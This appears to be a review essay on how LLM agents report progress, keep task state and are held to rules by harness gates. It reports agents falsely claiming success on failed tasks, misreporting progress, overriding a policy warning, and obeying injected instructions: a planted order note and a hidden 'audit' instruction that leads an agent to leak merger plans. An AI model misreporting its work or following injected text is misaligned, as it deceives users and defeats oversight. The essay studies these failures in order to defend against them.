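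Astra's mistakes were to keep reporting an earlier stage after the task was complete. It never reported completion in the 18 cases where the right outcome was to hand the customer over to a person, or in 42 others where the customer had not yet said anything to suggest the problem was solved. It was correct in 65 of the remaining 75. Astra may be waiting for the customer to confirm the repair, which is reasonable behaviour for a support agent. Wang and colleagues warn that they identified these confirmations by keyword and haven't shown that caution is the cause.

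An agent can also complete a task while misreporting its progress. In one successful GPT-5.5 run, the agent wrongly reported in both mid-task tags that it had not yet changed anything. A company that tested only whether its agent completes tasks would not notice these errors.

### Separating missing reports from wrong ones

Wang and colleagues built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted scenarios about scheduling and customer support, because natural conversations don't always include a report at the moment researchers want to test. Each scenario stops at five fixed points. At four, the model should write to the user and include a stage tag. At the fifth, it should call a tool without writing a tag. The agent's earlier messages are scripted too, so a mistake at one point can't affect the next.

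In one scenario, the user wants to move a meeting and notify the participants. The agent has moved the meeting and should now report that work remains. StageIF distinguishes four ways to fail:

- The model calls the next tool instead of reporting.
- It writes to the user but omits the tag.
- It writes a malformed tag.
- It writes a valid tag for the wrong stage.

In the main test, Qwen3.5-35B gave a correct report at 97.9% of checkpoints where it had finished the task, but at 1.2% of those where it was ready to act and 2.9% of those where it had completed one step. GPT-5.5 was much more even, at 54.4%, 58.2% and 34.5% in the same order. For six of the seven models, the rate of correct reports was significantly lower before completion than after it, by 29 to 89 percentage points. The 50,400 results are repeated measurements of 12 short scenarios, so they are much stronger evidence about those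 scenarios than about agents' work in general.

The errors differed from those on τ²-bench. Most were missing reports or tool calls in place of reports, and wrong stages were fairly rare. A tool call in place of a report may be a minor failure for the user, or even welcome, because the agent has continued the task. It is more serious in StageIF, where the model is also told to get confirmation before consequential actions. When Wang and colleagues excluded the checkpoints with tool calls, two models reported almost as accurately before completion as after it. Qwen3.5-122B, for example, was correct 59.5% of the time before and 61.3% after.

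Wang and colleagues found that putting a reminder about the tag immediately before the model's turn helped only a little. At the two points where the agent had an action available or pending, omissions fell from 25.4% to 16.6%, but the agent still called a tool instead of reporting about half the time, and correct reports rose only from 11.4% to 14.0%. The largest gain for any model across all checkpoints was 9.3 points. Turning on the model's reasoning didn't solve the problem either. In the four models where the researchers could verify the setting, it changed mid-task scores by between −12.5 and +7.5 points.

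Models also made more false claims of completion when they were told that another system would handle the unfinished step. Wang and colleagues tested this after removing the model's tool for that step. The share of checkpoints at which models reported the task complete rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the step was still undone. A model may have taken "completed" to mean that nothing remained for it to do, which would be a sensible reading of an unclear word. Such reports could still mislead users when several agents share a task. If the dinner agent passes the guest emails to another agent and then reports completion, the user may reasonably believe that the guests have received them.

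### What might explain the errors

The stage of a task, the length of the conversation and the available actions all change together, so these experiments can't show which of them causes the mid-task drop in reporting. Distance from the original instruction is unlikely to explain the drop by itself, because reporting usually recovers at the final checkpoint, which is furthest from that instruction.

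In one StageIF experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the model the correct stage in its input, so that it only had to copy the stage into the tag. This didn't generally close the gap. For the six models with a significant gap, even the upper end of the confidence interval for the improvement was no more than a sixth of the gap. Not knowing the stage therefore can't be the main reason those models failed to report it. Wang and colleagues suggest that writing a report competes with continuing to act, which would fit the many tool calls made in place of reports, but they don't claim to have established a mechanism.

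This explanation doesn't account for τ²-bench, where models did write tags but chose the wrong ones. They might have lost track of the task, interpreted the tags differently, or represented the stage correctly but written the wrong tag. For an open-weight model, a probe could help separate these possibilities by testing whether the activations contain the correct stage when the tag is wrong.

Follow-up questions repaired omissions better than wrong answers. When models had left out the tag, a separate question about the stage got the right answer in 98% of 2,654 requests, but the right answer was always "needs information", so a model that always gave that answer would have scored 100%. In another test, Wang and colleagues questioned models that had wrongly reported completion after only part of the work, and the models repeated the false report all 820 times. Removing the earlier wrong tag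 from the conversation hardly helped, which suggests that the models weren't just trying to stay consistent with it.

Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Bishop and colleagues with more favourable results. An agent operating a user interface estimated its progress at each step, and people judged 87.4% of its progress estimates and 97.3% of its completion estimates correct on a subset of 40 tasks. These results are hard to compare with GPT-4.1's single-digit scores because the experiment asked for an estimate at every step and checked it against human judgement instead of the state of the environment. The differences also mean that GPT-4.1's scores shouldn't be taken as a general measure of how well models understand their progress.

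### Training an agent to estimate progress

Training might help models that estimate their progress poorly when asked. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) first tested whether such estimates help an agent. They asked two models to estimate their progress before each action in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The success rate fell from 57.4% to 53.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 42.8% to 36.3% for GPT-5.1. One agent put its progress at 80% because it mistook an available colour option for one it had already selected.

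The models then received examples of earlier runs, with progress estimates that the same model had written after learning how each run ended. Success rose to 59.6% and 47.3%. But examples with random percentages and invented explanations gave 57.8% and 45.3%, so for GPT-5.1 more than half of the improvement came without meaningful estimates.

Their training method, RePro, uses the same idea of hindsight. At each step *t*, the agent acts and gives a live estimate, $\tilde p_t$, between 0 and 1. After the run ends, it reviews the whole run and the outcome and gives a second estimate, $p_t$. Training rewards the agent for completing the task, and two of the additional rewards are

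$$r_{\text{progress}}(t) = \beta(p_{t+1} - p_t), \qquad r_{\text{align}}(t) = \frac{\alpha}{T}\max(0,\ 1 - |p_t - \tilde p_t|),$$

where *T* is the number of steps and α and β set the size of each reward. The first applies at every step except the last and credits steps after which the hindsight estimate rises. Added over a run, these rewards come to $\beta(p_T - p_1)$, so the estimates in between determine which steps receive credit but not the total. The second rewards live estimates that agree with hindsight. The agent writes both estimates, so agreement shows consistency and doesn't guarantee that either is right.

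RePro raised average success on WebShop by 9.0, 11.6 and 5.8 percentage points for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, compared with similar training that included progress estimates but not hindsight. It also improved average success on simulated household tasks and box-pushing puzzles. This is decent evidence that hindsight estimates help train small models to act.

The evidence that these agents report progress more accurately is much weaker. Ma and colleagues say that tasks of this kind have no objective measure of progress to check the estimates against, so they compared the estimates from successful and failed runs. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the average gap was 31.6 percentage points with RePro and 1.1 for the baseline. But the agent made the RePro estimates after learning the outcome, so a large gap is unsurprising. It doesn't show that a user watching the live estimates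 could tell a failing run from a successful one.

### False claims of success

A harness that doesn't use an agent's interim reports may still rely on its final one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies *false success*, where an agent claims to have completed a task but the environment shows otherwise. The main dataset has 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. For the 1,730 runs that failed, a program classified the agent's closing message by looking for phrases such as "has been processed" or "I cannot". Its labels matched human labels in 91.5% of 200 cases.

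Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but in only 3% of failed telecom runs. A user who reads a claim of success wants to know how likely it is to be false. If agents also claimed success in every successful run, about 11% of success claims were false in the airline tasks, 12% in retail and 0.4% in telecom.

Advani suggests that telecom is different because the simulated customer can check the result independently and, if their phone still doesn't work, tell the agent before it closes the case. That is plausible, but the telecom tasks differ from the others in many ways, and Advani acknowledges that testing the explanation would take more environments of this kind. When Wang and colleagues ran the telecom tasks without a customer, GPT-4.1 signalled that it was done but scored zero on 63 of 114, and GPT-5.5 did so on 30. Those runs don't isolate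 the effect of removing the customer either, and a zero score doesn't prove that the model claimed success.

The second dataset comes from AppWorld, the set of simulated apps mentioned earlier. The agents wrote "success" or "fail" to a database, so Advani didn't have to interpret their wording. Of the 1,879 failed runs with such a report, the agents marked 75.8% as successes. The models were of GPT-4o's generation, and the figure leaves out agents that stopped without reporting anything, so it is a poor guide to how often current agents report a failed run as a success.

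A second model that reads the run may not reliably catch false claims. Advani tested five judges on τ²-bench, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini, on how well they separated false successes from real ones. No judge had an AUROC above 0.65, even with the full task specification. AUROC here is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Confident closing language made judges more likely to conclude that the agent had finished, whether or not it had.

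A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. It had an advantage over the judges because it was trained on labelled τ²-bench runs, while they had only their instructions. A company would need its own labelled failures to train one, and the predictive words might differ for another agent.

### Loops that repeat without improving

An agent that judges its own work after each cycle can also mistake activity for improvement. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, call this "elaborate stagnation". An agent with an open-ended goal keeps producing new analyses, plans and checks and logs them as progress, while nothing improves in the outside world. Wang and colleagues summarise their pilot study of one long-running loop, in which the agent claimed an improvement in every cycle but most cycles showed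 no measured gain. Because the study covers a single loop, it can't show how often this happens.

Park and Choi argue that a built-in judge often can't correct the problem, because it reads only what the agent puts into the conversation. Suppose an agent is trying to increase sign-ups to a newsletter. A judge can assess whether its latest plan sounds convincing, but only the subscriber list shows whether anyone has signed up. Advani's results fit this argument, but the judges in that study failed even when they could read the tools' output, so access to evidence may not be enough.

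A loop may also never end if its only exit is a signal from the model, because nothing forces the model to send it. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou et al., 2026) examined the code of 6,549 agent repositories for endless loops and, according to Wang and colleagues, did not count an exit that depends on the model as a limit. A fixed cap on steps guarantees that the loop ends. The default is 5 in one strategy in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, 20 in Vercel's kit and 500 in OpenHands. A cap limits the cost of a stuck agent but doesn't show how far its task has progressed, and a low cap will also cut off agents that are working properly.

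### Choosing a stopping rule

A rate of false reports that seems harmless for a progress display can be too high for a stopping rule, because the chance of a false stop grows with each report, as it does with a probe's false alarms. If a model wrongly claims completion in 2% of its mid-task reports, independently each time, a harness that stops at the first such claim will cut short 45% of runs with 30 mid-task reports.

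Wang and colleagues compared stopping rules on two-step tasks in a simulated environment, with eight models and 576 runs for each version. One rule ended the run if the model reported completion or left out its stage tag. Another returned control to the user whenever the model replied without calling a tool. Under a third, the harness checked the environment directly and prompted the agent to continue if work remained.

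| Stopping rule | Task completed (%) | Ended by a missing tag (%) | Ended by a false completion report (%) | Stalled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage tag | 40.8 | 22.7 | 1.6 | 33.3 |
| Reply without a tool call | 53.8 | 0 | 0 | 45.5 |
| Harness checks, basic prompt to continue | 40.8 | 0 | 0 | 59.0 |
| Harness checks, prompt allows default values | 81.1 | 0 | 0 | 18.6 |

A run stalls when the agent writes to a user who has nothing to add. Agents completed 13.0 percentage points fewer tasks with the stage tag than with the tool-call rule (95% confidence interval 7.1 to 19.4). This difference may not be due to the stopping rule alone, because only the agents using tags had instructions to write them. Seven models did better without the tag, by 4 to 68 points, and one did worse, by 25 points.

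False completion reports ended few runs here, partly because two-step tasks offer few opportunities for them. Missing tags ended far more. A harness could avoid much of this by prompting the agent for the tag again or continuing without it, although Wang and colleagues didn't test such a harness.

The last two rows show that checking the environment isn't enough by itself. Both versions checked it to determine whether the task was complete, but the more successful one also told the agent to use default values for missing information, which doubled the completion rate. The user's messages under the first two rules already included this permission, so the 81.1% is the fairest figure to compare with theirs. But the harness also changed how the agent received its instructions to continue, so the environment check may not account for the whole improvement.

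Wang and colleagues conclude that a harness should treat a model's progress report as evidence to compare with independent records, where they exist, and shouldn't let the report alone control the task. This requires a record of the task that doesn't depend on the agent's account.

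## Does it help to keep the task's state outside the model?

An agent's record of its task normally sits in the conversation, mixed with tool results and messages, and every compaction rewrites it. Developers therefore often keep a second record in a file, a database or the harness. Some developers only show this record to the model, while others use it to decide what the agent may do next.

### What a summary leaves out

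*Slipstream* (2026) reports that harnesses now start compaction well before the context window is full because models become less reliable as their input grows. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that information missing from the summary doesn't reach the model again in that session. The agent can reopen a file, but it usually can't recover an instruction the user gave in passing.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) measures how often summaries drop such instructions. It studies *side constraints*, which are lasting conditions on how the agent should do a task, such as "ask me before you delete anything". In its example, a summary leaves out the condition and describes the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user says to continue, the agent deletes ten emails without approval. On a test set of naturally occurring constraints from coding work, no setup kept more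 than 28.6%.

By contrast, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) seems to suggest that keeping state outside the model doesn't consistently help. Two models with million-token context windows performed about equally well on long tasks whether compaction started at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. Saving the full history to a file before each compaction didn't consistently beat an ordinary summary written by the model.

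Both results can be true because benchmarks usually grade the finished work, and an agent that deletes the right emails without asking leaves the same mailbox as one that asked. A coding agent can also recover a lot of lost information by rereading the code. An agent may therefore finish the task from a summary that omits the user's constraints. *Lost in Context Compaction* addresses this by extracting the constraints and storing them separately from the summary, much as Joshi reloads standing rules.

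Summaries can also keep statements that are no longer true. "All tests pass" may be correct when the agent runs the tests but wrong after its next edit. *MemTrace* (2026) presents a memory system for coding agents that restores only the evidence that still applies to the current code. It reports better results on three coding benchmarks than the methods it was compared with.

### The records that developers keep

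Zhou and colleagues compare an outside record to a shopping list. The list helps because the shopper only has to recognise items instead of recalling them, even though it doesn't improve the shopper's memory. A task list does the same for a model that starts a session with no memory of the last one.

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* took up the problem of work that spans many context windows. Its solution starts with an "initializer" agent, which turns a request such as "build a Slack clone" into a set of files. A coding agent then builds one feature at a time over many sessions. A talk page from the conference AI Engineer (2026) lists the files:

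- a feature list, with a flag for whether each feature passes its tests
- a progress file
- a code repository with its history of changes
- a script that sets up the project

The team stored the feature list as JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite it in that format.

By March 2026, Anthropic was using three agents (a planner, a generator and an evaluator) and still passing structured files from one session to the next. InfoQ (2026), a trade publication, reports that a run took five to fifteen iterations and sometimes lasted four hours. Adding a separate evaluator means the agent that wrote a feature is no longer the only one judging whether it works.

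According to a summary on the Chinese developer site CSDN, OpenAI similarly recommends giving Codex a map of the repository instead of a huge manual, and keeping plans and decision logs in the repository, where the agent can find them. A simple version of this setup is quick to build. Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a script and a JSON file. In his view, most of what Google and Anthropic sell is the work of making that pattern recoverable, secure and observable at scale.

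Some of this advice goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it approached its context limit, so the harness began giving it a fresh context. Anthropic says the assumption behind this change no longer held with Claude Opus 4.5. Chen and colleagues also consider it an open problem how much of an agent's ability on long tasks comes from the model and how much from the harness. One company's success with progress files is therefore limited evidence that they will help with a different model.

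If the coding agent sets a feature's flag itself, the flag is just another progress report. Several research systems add a check that doesn't rely on what the agent reports. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) checks claims of completion before they enter the task state. After a failure, it resumes from the last checked state and drops the failed conversation. *StateAct* (2026), which is about agents that operate computers, keeps a checklist outside the message history and reinserts it every turn, so compaction can't remove it. Before the agent may finish, a separate check reads the saved data and ignores the agent's description of it. In one run, this check found that the calendar held only 8 of the 14 required events. The check is reliable for structural gaps like that one, but not for every kind of error.

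*Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) uses an ordinary program called Ledger to track what a coding agent has read, changed and tried. Ledger adds a compact version of this record to the end of the model's input. It also checks each proposed command against the record and intervenes if the command would pointlessly repeat something the agent has already done. None of this needs extra model calls.

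*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) describes three other kinds of record. Magentic-One, a team of agents from Microsoft, has a coordinating model that keeps a *task ledger* and a progress ledger and rewrites both in prose as the work advances. LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, saves *checkpoints*, which are copies of the agent's state that a later session can load. A checkpoint preserves whatever the state contains, but LangGraph has no built-in status for blocked or cancelled steps. *Workflow engines* such as Temporal and Airflow have such statuses built in. They hold the list of steps themselves and don't start a step until its prerequisites are finished.

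| Record | Who updates it | What marks a step as done | Can it block a step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To-do list or progress file | Usually the agent | The agent's edit, sometimes after a test | No |
| Task ledger | A coordinating model | That model's judgement | No |
| Checkpoint | The harness | Whatever the developer has defined | No |
| Workflow engine | The engine | The engine's record that the step ran | Yes |

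A developer has to define a workflow engine's steps in advance. That suits some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed, which fix the order of their agent's tasks before it runs. It is less suited to a user who describes a new project in conversation and changes the plan halfway through.

### A task-state machine built from the user's request

Zhang and colleagues built a record that works like a workflow engine's but comes from the conversation. They then varied how strongly it acted on the agent while keeping the model, the tasks and the rules the same. The record, which they call a *task-state machine*, has four parts:

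$$G = (V, E, \sigma, \alpha).$$

*V* is the set of steps, and *E* says which steps require which others. The function σ gives each step's status, and α is the set of finished steps that the user has explicitly asked to have redone. Nobody sets a status directly. The program derives it from what has happened:

$$\sigma(v)=\begin{cases}\text{CANCELLED} & \text{if the user has cancelled } v,\\ \text{DONE} & \text{if a receipt for } v \text{ exists},\\ \text{BLOCKED} & \text{if a prerequisite of } v \text{ is not done},\\ \text{TODO} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

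A *receipt* is evidence that the agent carried out a step. In the main experiment, it is a line in the agent's reply that contains the step's secret code and the number of the current work order. In a version with real tools, it is a stamp that the tool leaves in a file. Without a receipt, the step's status does not change, even if the agent writes "I have sent the contract".

In the dinner example, cancelling the old table would require a booking at the new restaurant. If only a confirmed reservation counted as a receipt, a reply of "Request received" would leave the booking at TODO and the cancellation BLOCKED. If any reply without an error counted, the machine would make the same mistake as the agent. The experiment doesn't test what should count as a receipt, because its tools never fail and nothing in it expires.

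Each test episode is a scripted conversation of 44 turns about a purchasing project, with steps such as collecting requirements, choosing a vendor and placing the order. The user asks for steps out of order and changes the plan midway. Some messages are traps, such as a request for a step that is still blocked or a fresh mention of one that is already finished. The state reaches the agent in one of four ways:

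- **Transcript.** The agent has the user's instructions and the conversation so far, and has to work out the state from them.
- **Checklist.** Every user message also includes an accurate list of the steps and their statuses.
- **Directive.** A *matcher*, which is a separate call to the same model, works out which step the message is about. The program then adds one line with an instruction, for example that the step is already done and the agent shouldn't redo it.
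- **Enforcement.** The agent gets the same directive, and a gate also refuses to record any work on a step that is blocked, cancelled or already done.

An episode counts as a strict success only if the agent handles every step correctly. Given only the transcript, the larger model handled 91% of the scored turns correctly in ten-step projects but still failed 62% of the episodes.

### The agent that repeated a finished step

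In one episode, an agent had the right record available but acted against it. At turn 15, the agent obtained an insurance certificate and produced a receipt. At turn 20, the user mentioned the delivery insurance again, giving a new work-order number but not asking the agent to redo anything. Under the user's instructions, the agent was to do each step once and, if the user mentioned a finished step again, only confirm that it was done.

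With only the transcript, the agent booked the certificate a second time. With the checklist, it wrote that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist, but we proceed", and booked it again anyway. With the directive, it confirmed the earlier work and booked nothing. It did the same under enforcement, so there was no repeat booking for the gate to block.

Zhang and colleagues then replayed 248 such moments, changing one thing at a time and sampling eight replies for each:

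| What the agent received | Replies that repeated the finished step |
|---|---|
| The original conversation | 21% |
| An accurate checklist beside the request | 10% |
| The same checklist in the standing instructions | 21% |
| "Already done, do not redo" beside the request | 1% |
| The same directive in the standing instructions | 9% |
| Its own earlier booking line rewritten as prose | 36% |
| Its own earlier reply deleted | 79% |

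The agent seems to have relied mainly on its own earlier booking line. In most of its mistakes, it never mentioned that the step was already done. It checked the prerequisites, found them satisfied and went ahead as though the request were new. The checklist's position also mattered a great deal, since a checklist in the standing instructions had no measurable effect.

The last two rows resemble what compaction does when it turns earlier replies into prose or drops them. But the effect was much weaker when the agent acted through real tool calls. In that setup, the agent repeated the step in 9% of replies with the original conversation, 8% after the rewrite and 13% after the deletion.

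### How much each strength of coupling helped

These are the strict success rates for projects of ten steps, with 128 episodes behind each figure:

| How the state reached the agent | Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | Qwen3-235B, reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Checklist | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Directive | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Enforcement | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

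The enforcement score is weak evidence about the agent, because the gate refuses any wrong booking. A script with no memory that tried to book every request would score 0.99 behind the same gate.

Part of the difference comes from how the researchers counted bookings. Agents sometimes correctly declined a cancelled step but quoted its code and work-order number, and the main scoring counted that as a booking. Under a more lenient scoring that ignores codes inside refusals, the first column becomes 0.50, 0.79, 0.90 and 0.98. The checklist then looks much more useful, and the gap between directive and enforcement is no longer statistically significant. With real tools, where quoting a code does nothing, the larger model scored 0.34, 0.62, 0.96 and 0.98 over 50 episodes. The gate refused no calls in those runs, so for this model the benefit of enforcement came almost entirely from the directive.

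When the larger model reasoned before each reply, the differences between neighbouring rows in the table were no longer significant. On denser projects of 15 steps, the model with reasoning scored 0.63 with the transcript, 0.88 with the checklist, 0.95 with directives and 0.93 with enforcement. These results depended on the instructions stating that each step happens once. In an earlier version without that sentence, the reasoning model scored only 0.29 from the transcript on ten steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, succeeded in 16 of 32 episodes at first, and in all 32 when the researchers added the sentence and allowed it to reason. For a strong model that reasons, a clear instruction may therefore provide much of the benefit of an external record, at least in short projects with a cooperative user.

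These projects were short compared with the work real agents do. The average input with the transcript alone was about 3,000 tokens, so the experiment shows how agents use a record when they still have the whole history. Its closest test of a lost history used two memory systems that replaced the transcript with the instructions, the last two exchanges and some retrieved material. The larger model completed at most 2 of 128 episodes with these systems, because the retrieved material often omitted what the agent still had to do.

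### Why the agent's own ledger beat an accurate checklist

Zhang and colleagues also asked the agent to track its own progress by writing a status line whenever a step changed. The program showed the agent these lines every turn without checking them. Without reasoning, the larger model scored 0.70 on ten steps and 0.79 on 15, compared with 0.55 and 0.59 with the accurate checklist.

They suggest that writing down a status constrains a model's later behaviour more than reading one does. This fits the replayed conversations, in which the agent relied on its own earlier lines. But the lenient scoring removes most of the ledger's advantage, leaving it at 0.81 against 0.79 on ten steps and 0.80 against 0.77 on 15. So much of that advantage may come from agents quoting fewer codes when they declined a step. That could still matter in a system that acts on any code it finds in a reply, but it is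 weaker evidence that the agents understood the task better.

The ledger didn't prevent repeats either. In 46 cases, the agent redid a finished step when the user mentioned it, and in 44 of those its ledger already marked the step as done.

### When the record or the matcher is wrong

An incorrect record can do more damage through a directive than through a checklist, because the agent obeys the directive. When Zhang and colleagues had another model reword the user's requests, the matcher's accuracy fell from 100% to about 98%. Nearly all the new errors came from one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition", which the matcher confused with a neighbouring step. Success fell from 0.92 to 0.58 with directives and from 1.00 to 0.78 with enforcement. Success hardly changed with the checklist, since the agent usually understood the phrase when it had no directive to follow.

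Inserting random errors into the gate's record lowered success from 0.98 to 0.72 with an average of 0.8 errors per episode, and to 0.06 with about 6.5. Falsely marking a step as done was especially harmful because the agent then never carried it out. Recalculating the statuses from the stored receipts would have corrected almost all of the affected decisions, which is a good reason to keep the receipts as well as the current status.

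Refusals can also mislead the user. When the smaller model's bookings were refused, 70 of 86 replies read as though the booking had been made, because the model received the refusal only on the next turn. Sending the refusal back within the same turn, before the user saw a reply, reduced this to 0 of 89.

The gate also doesn't check whether the user requested a step. In the version with real tools, when the user asked for a blocked step, the smaller model sometimes carried out the missing prerequisites itself and then the step. The gate allowed each action at the time, but the user had requested only the last one. A stricter gate that also refused unrequested steps raised success from 0.88 to 0.96, although with 50 episodes that difference could be due to chance.

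### Failures that a record can and can't settle

Zhang and colleagues tried the same approach on two benchmarks they hadn't designed. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a model turned the airline's written policy into 16 rules, and a gate checked each proposed change against these rules and the reservation database. The larger model's success rate rose from 39% to 54%, a gain of 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 26).

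Showing the agent the relevant facts from the database raised success to 0.52, and a warning it could override raised it to 0.49. These results are too close to the gate's to establish that the agent completes more tasks with the gate than with the facts or the warning. Changes that broke the rules fell from 26 with no intervention to 8 with the warning, 4 with the facts and none with the gate. In one case, the agent overrode a warning and cancelled a reservation as a "goodwill gesture" because the simulated customer claimed that a colleague had promised it.

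The gate made little difference for the smaller model, whose success rate rose from 0.730 to 0.755, well within chance variation. Only 7 of its 200 runs without the gate contained anything the rules would have caught, compared with 24 of 100 for the larger model. Its mistakes were mostly wrong flights, payments or passenger details in changes that the policy allowed.

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests *prospective memory*, the ability to carry out an intention when a later cue arises. An agent goes through a simulated week and has to notice when a deferred task falls due, for example at a certain time or after an event in the story. Across eight models and eight configurations, the best F1 score was 65.1%. F1 is high only if the agent selects most of the tasks that are due and few that aren't. *TriggerBench* (2026) found that with inputs of 100,000 tokens, models could still retrieve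 an intention almost perfectly when asked, but were much worse at acting on it unprompted.

On one released week of PM-Bench, Zhang and colleagues kept a record of each intention and its cue. They tested two gates. One refused only tasks that the record listed as done or cancelled, while the other refused any task whose cue the matcher hadn't recognised. Their average F1 scores over four runs were:

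| How the record was used | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Agent's own ledger | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Checklist | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Directive | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gate based on recorded status | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Gate based on the matcher's judgement | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The checklist, which had done poorly on the purchasing projects, was the best method here or tied for best. It reminded the agent what each intention was waiting for. But it didn't make the agent look for hidden cues, and the larger model missed all 15 tasks whose cue was in a hidden channel it had to query.

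The gate that relied on the matcher did worst with the smaller model, whose matcher recognised only 37% of the tasks that were due. With that model, the gate blocked about 22 selections per run, and 17 of those selections were correct.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the different results to whether the recorded state is enough to tell if an action is wrong. A program can look up whether a step is finished or whether a ticket qualifies for cancellation. It can't look up whether a sentence in a story counts as the cue for an errand, so a gate has to enforce somebody's reading of the sentence, which may be wrong. In the dinner example, a database can show whether the new table is confirmed, but not whether the restaurant suits the guests.

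A builder can estimate a gate's benefit before installing it by running past transcripts through its rules and counting the failures the rules would have caught. Zhang and colleagues did this for another small model, found that the rules applied in only 3 of 100 runs, and decided a gate wasn't worth testing.

### PABU, a model trained to carry a progress record

All these records are additions to a model that hasn't been trained to use them. Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PABU*, train a model to maintain a short record and to act from it without seeing the full history. After step *n*, the record is

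$$b_n = [\,q,\ p_n,\ \mathcal{A}_{\text{att}},\ \mathcal{A}_{\text{available}},\ \mathcal{O}_{\text{saved}}\,].$$

It holds the user's request *q*, a short description of the current stage $p_n$, the actions already tried at that stage, the actions now available, and a few saved observations. The list of attempts is there because an agent given only its current stage might repeat an action that had just failed.

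At each step, the model decides in a single call whether to save the latest observation, then whether the current stage is complete, and then what to do next. In a task such as heating and drinking milk, it might stay at the "find the milk" stage through several failed searches and move to the next stage once it has the carton.

Jiang and colleagues start from successful runs and identify the actions each run needed to succeed. A language model describes the stage each action completes and marks the observations needed later, and people verify its labels. The agent then learns to predict the stage, the observations to keep and the next action. Where the original run took a detour, the training data replaces it with the next necessary action.

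Across eight simulated environments, the trained agent completed 81.0% of tasks, which Jiang and colleagues describe as a 23.9% improvement on the best earlier models that used the full history. It also needed fewer steps, averaging 9.5 compared with 13.0. They report that removing either the progress prediction or the selective saving made the agent worse. Some of the speed gain may come from training on runs without detours, which would probably also help an agent with the full history.

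The model decides when a stage is complete, and nothing checks that decision against the environment during a run. If it moved to the next stage after "Request received", it might discard the message that would have revealed the mistake. The tasks averaged under ten steps, so these results also don't show whether such a record would stay accurate over hundreds of steps.

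## How are rules enforced while an agent runs?

A gate can enforce the order of steps, and it can also enforce a company's rules about who may receive a refund, which data may leave its systems and what an agent may tell a customer. A program can check some of these rules against a database before an action takes effect. Other rules depend on what a text means, so they need a judge, which can be wrong.

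### A refund request at the gate

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that checks every tool call before it reaches the tool. The refund example below is invented, but it follows the paper's procedure and uses rules modelled on its rules for a shop.

A customer wants to return a lamp that cost $40. The agent looks up the order and finds a note that an attacker planted in the comments. According to the note, the customer has already agreed to take the money on gift card 77. The agent acts on the note and proposes a $40 refund for order 1182 to gift card 77.

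The harness holds the call and passes it to the gate. The gate ignores the note, because text in a tool's output doesn't count as evidence. It takes its facts from the shop's database and from its own journal of the run, then applies the rules:

| Rule | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The customer is logged in and owns the order | The account matches the order | Met |
| The customer has received the item | The order's status is "delivered" | Met |
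| The agent has read the order's status | The journal shows the lookup | Met |
| The money goes back to the original payment method | The customer paid by bank card, but the call names a gift card | Not met |
| The customer has confirmed this exact refund | The journal has no confirmation | Not met |

LEANGUARD has three kinds of rule. *Permits* list what the agent may do at all, *requirements* are conditions that have to hold, and *forbids* rule an action out whatever else is true. The gate allows a call only if

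$$\text{(some permit applies)} \wedge \text{(every requirement holds)} \wedge \text{(no forbid applies)} \wedge \text{(no check ends in an error)}.$$

The last condition matters when a record is missing. Suppose a rule bars refunds to accounts on a fraud list, and the list fails to load. A carelessly written program would find no match and allow the refund. LEANGUARD treats the failed lookup as an error and blocks the refund.

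The gate refuses the lamp refund because it fails two rules. It sends the agent the names of those rules and a plain-language hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm a refund to the original card". The customer then approves $40 to that card on a screen that the agent can't fill in. The gate stores this approval with the order, the amount, the card and the current state of the records, so the agent can't use it for a $400 refund or a second refund. The agent then proposes the corrected call, which satisfies every rule.

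Before the tool runs, the gate records in its journal that the refund is in progress, so if the connection drops and the agent tries again, the gate won't send the money twice. The dinner agent that booked a second table after losing a confirmation had no such protection.

### The same rule in a prompt

A company could instead write "refund only to the original payment method" in the agent's standing instructions. This is quick and often works. Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench with the written policy in the prompt and no gate. At least 33 rule-breaking calls took effect, in 28 of 1,390 conversations (2%). The true number may be higher, because the researchers couldn't check afterwards whether customers had consented.

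Prompts can fail much more often when somebody is attacking the agent. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running GPT-4.1-mini some classified files and an email tool, and asked it to summarise an outside document. The document contained hidden instructions, presented as part of a compulsory audit, to send top-secret merger plans to an outside address. The agent sent the plans in all five trials even though its prompt warned against leaking data. With a gate, it leaked nothing in five trials under each of three sets of rules, and it still completed an ordinary email task every time. The test shows that a prompted rule can fail completely, but it used only one attack on a small model, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

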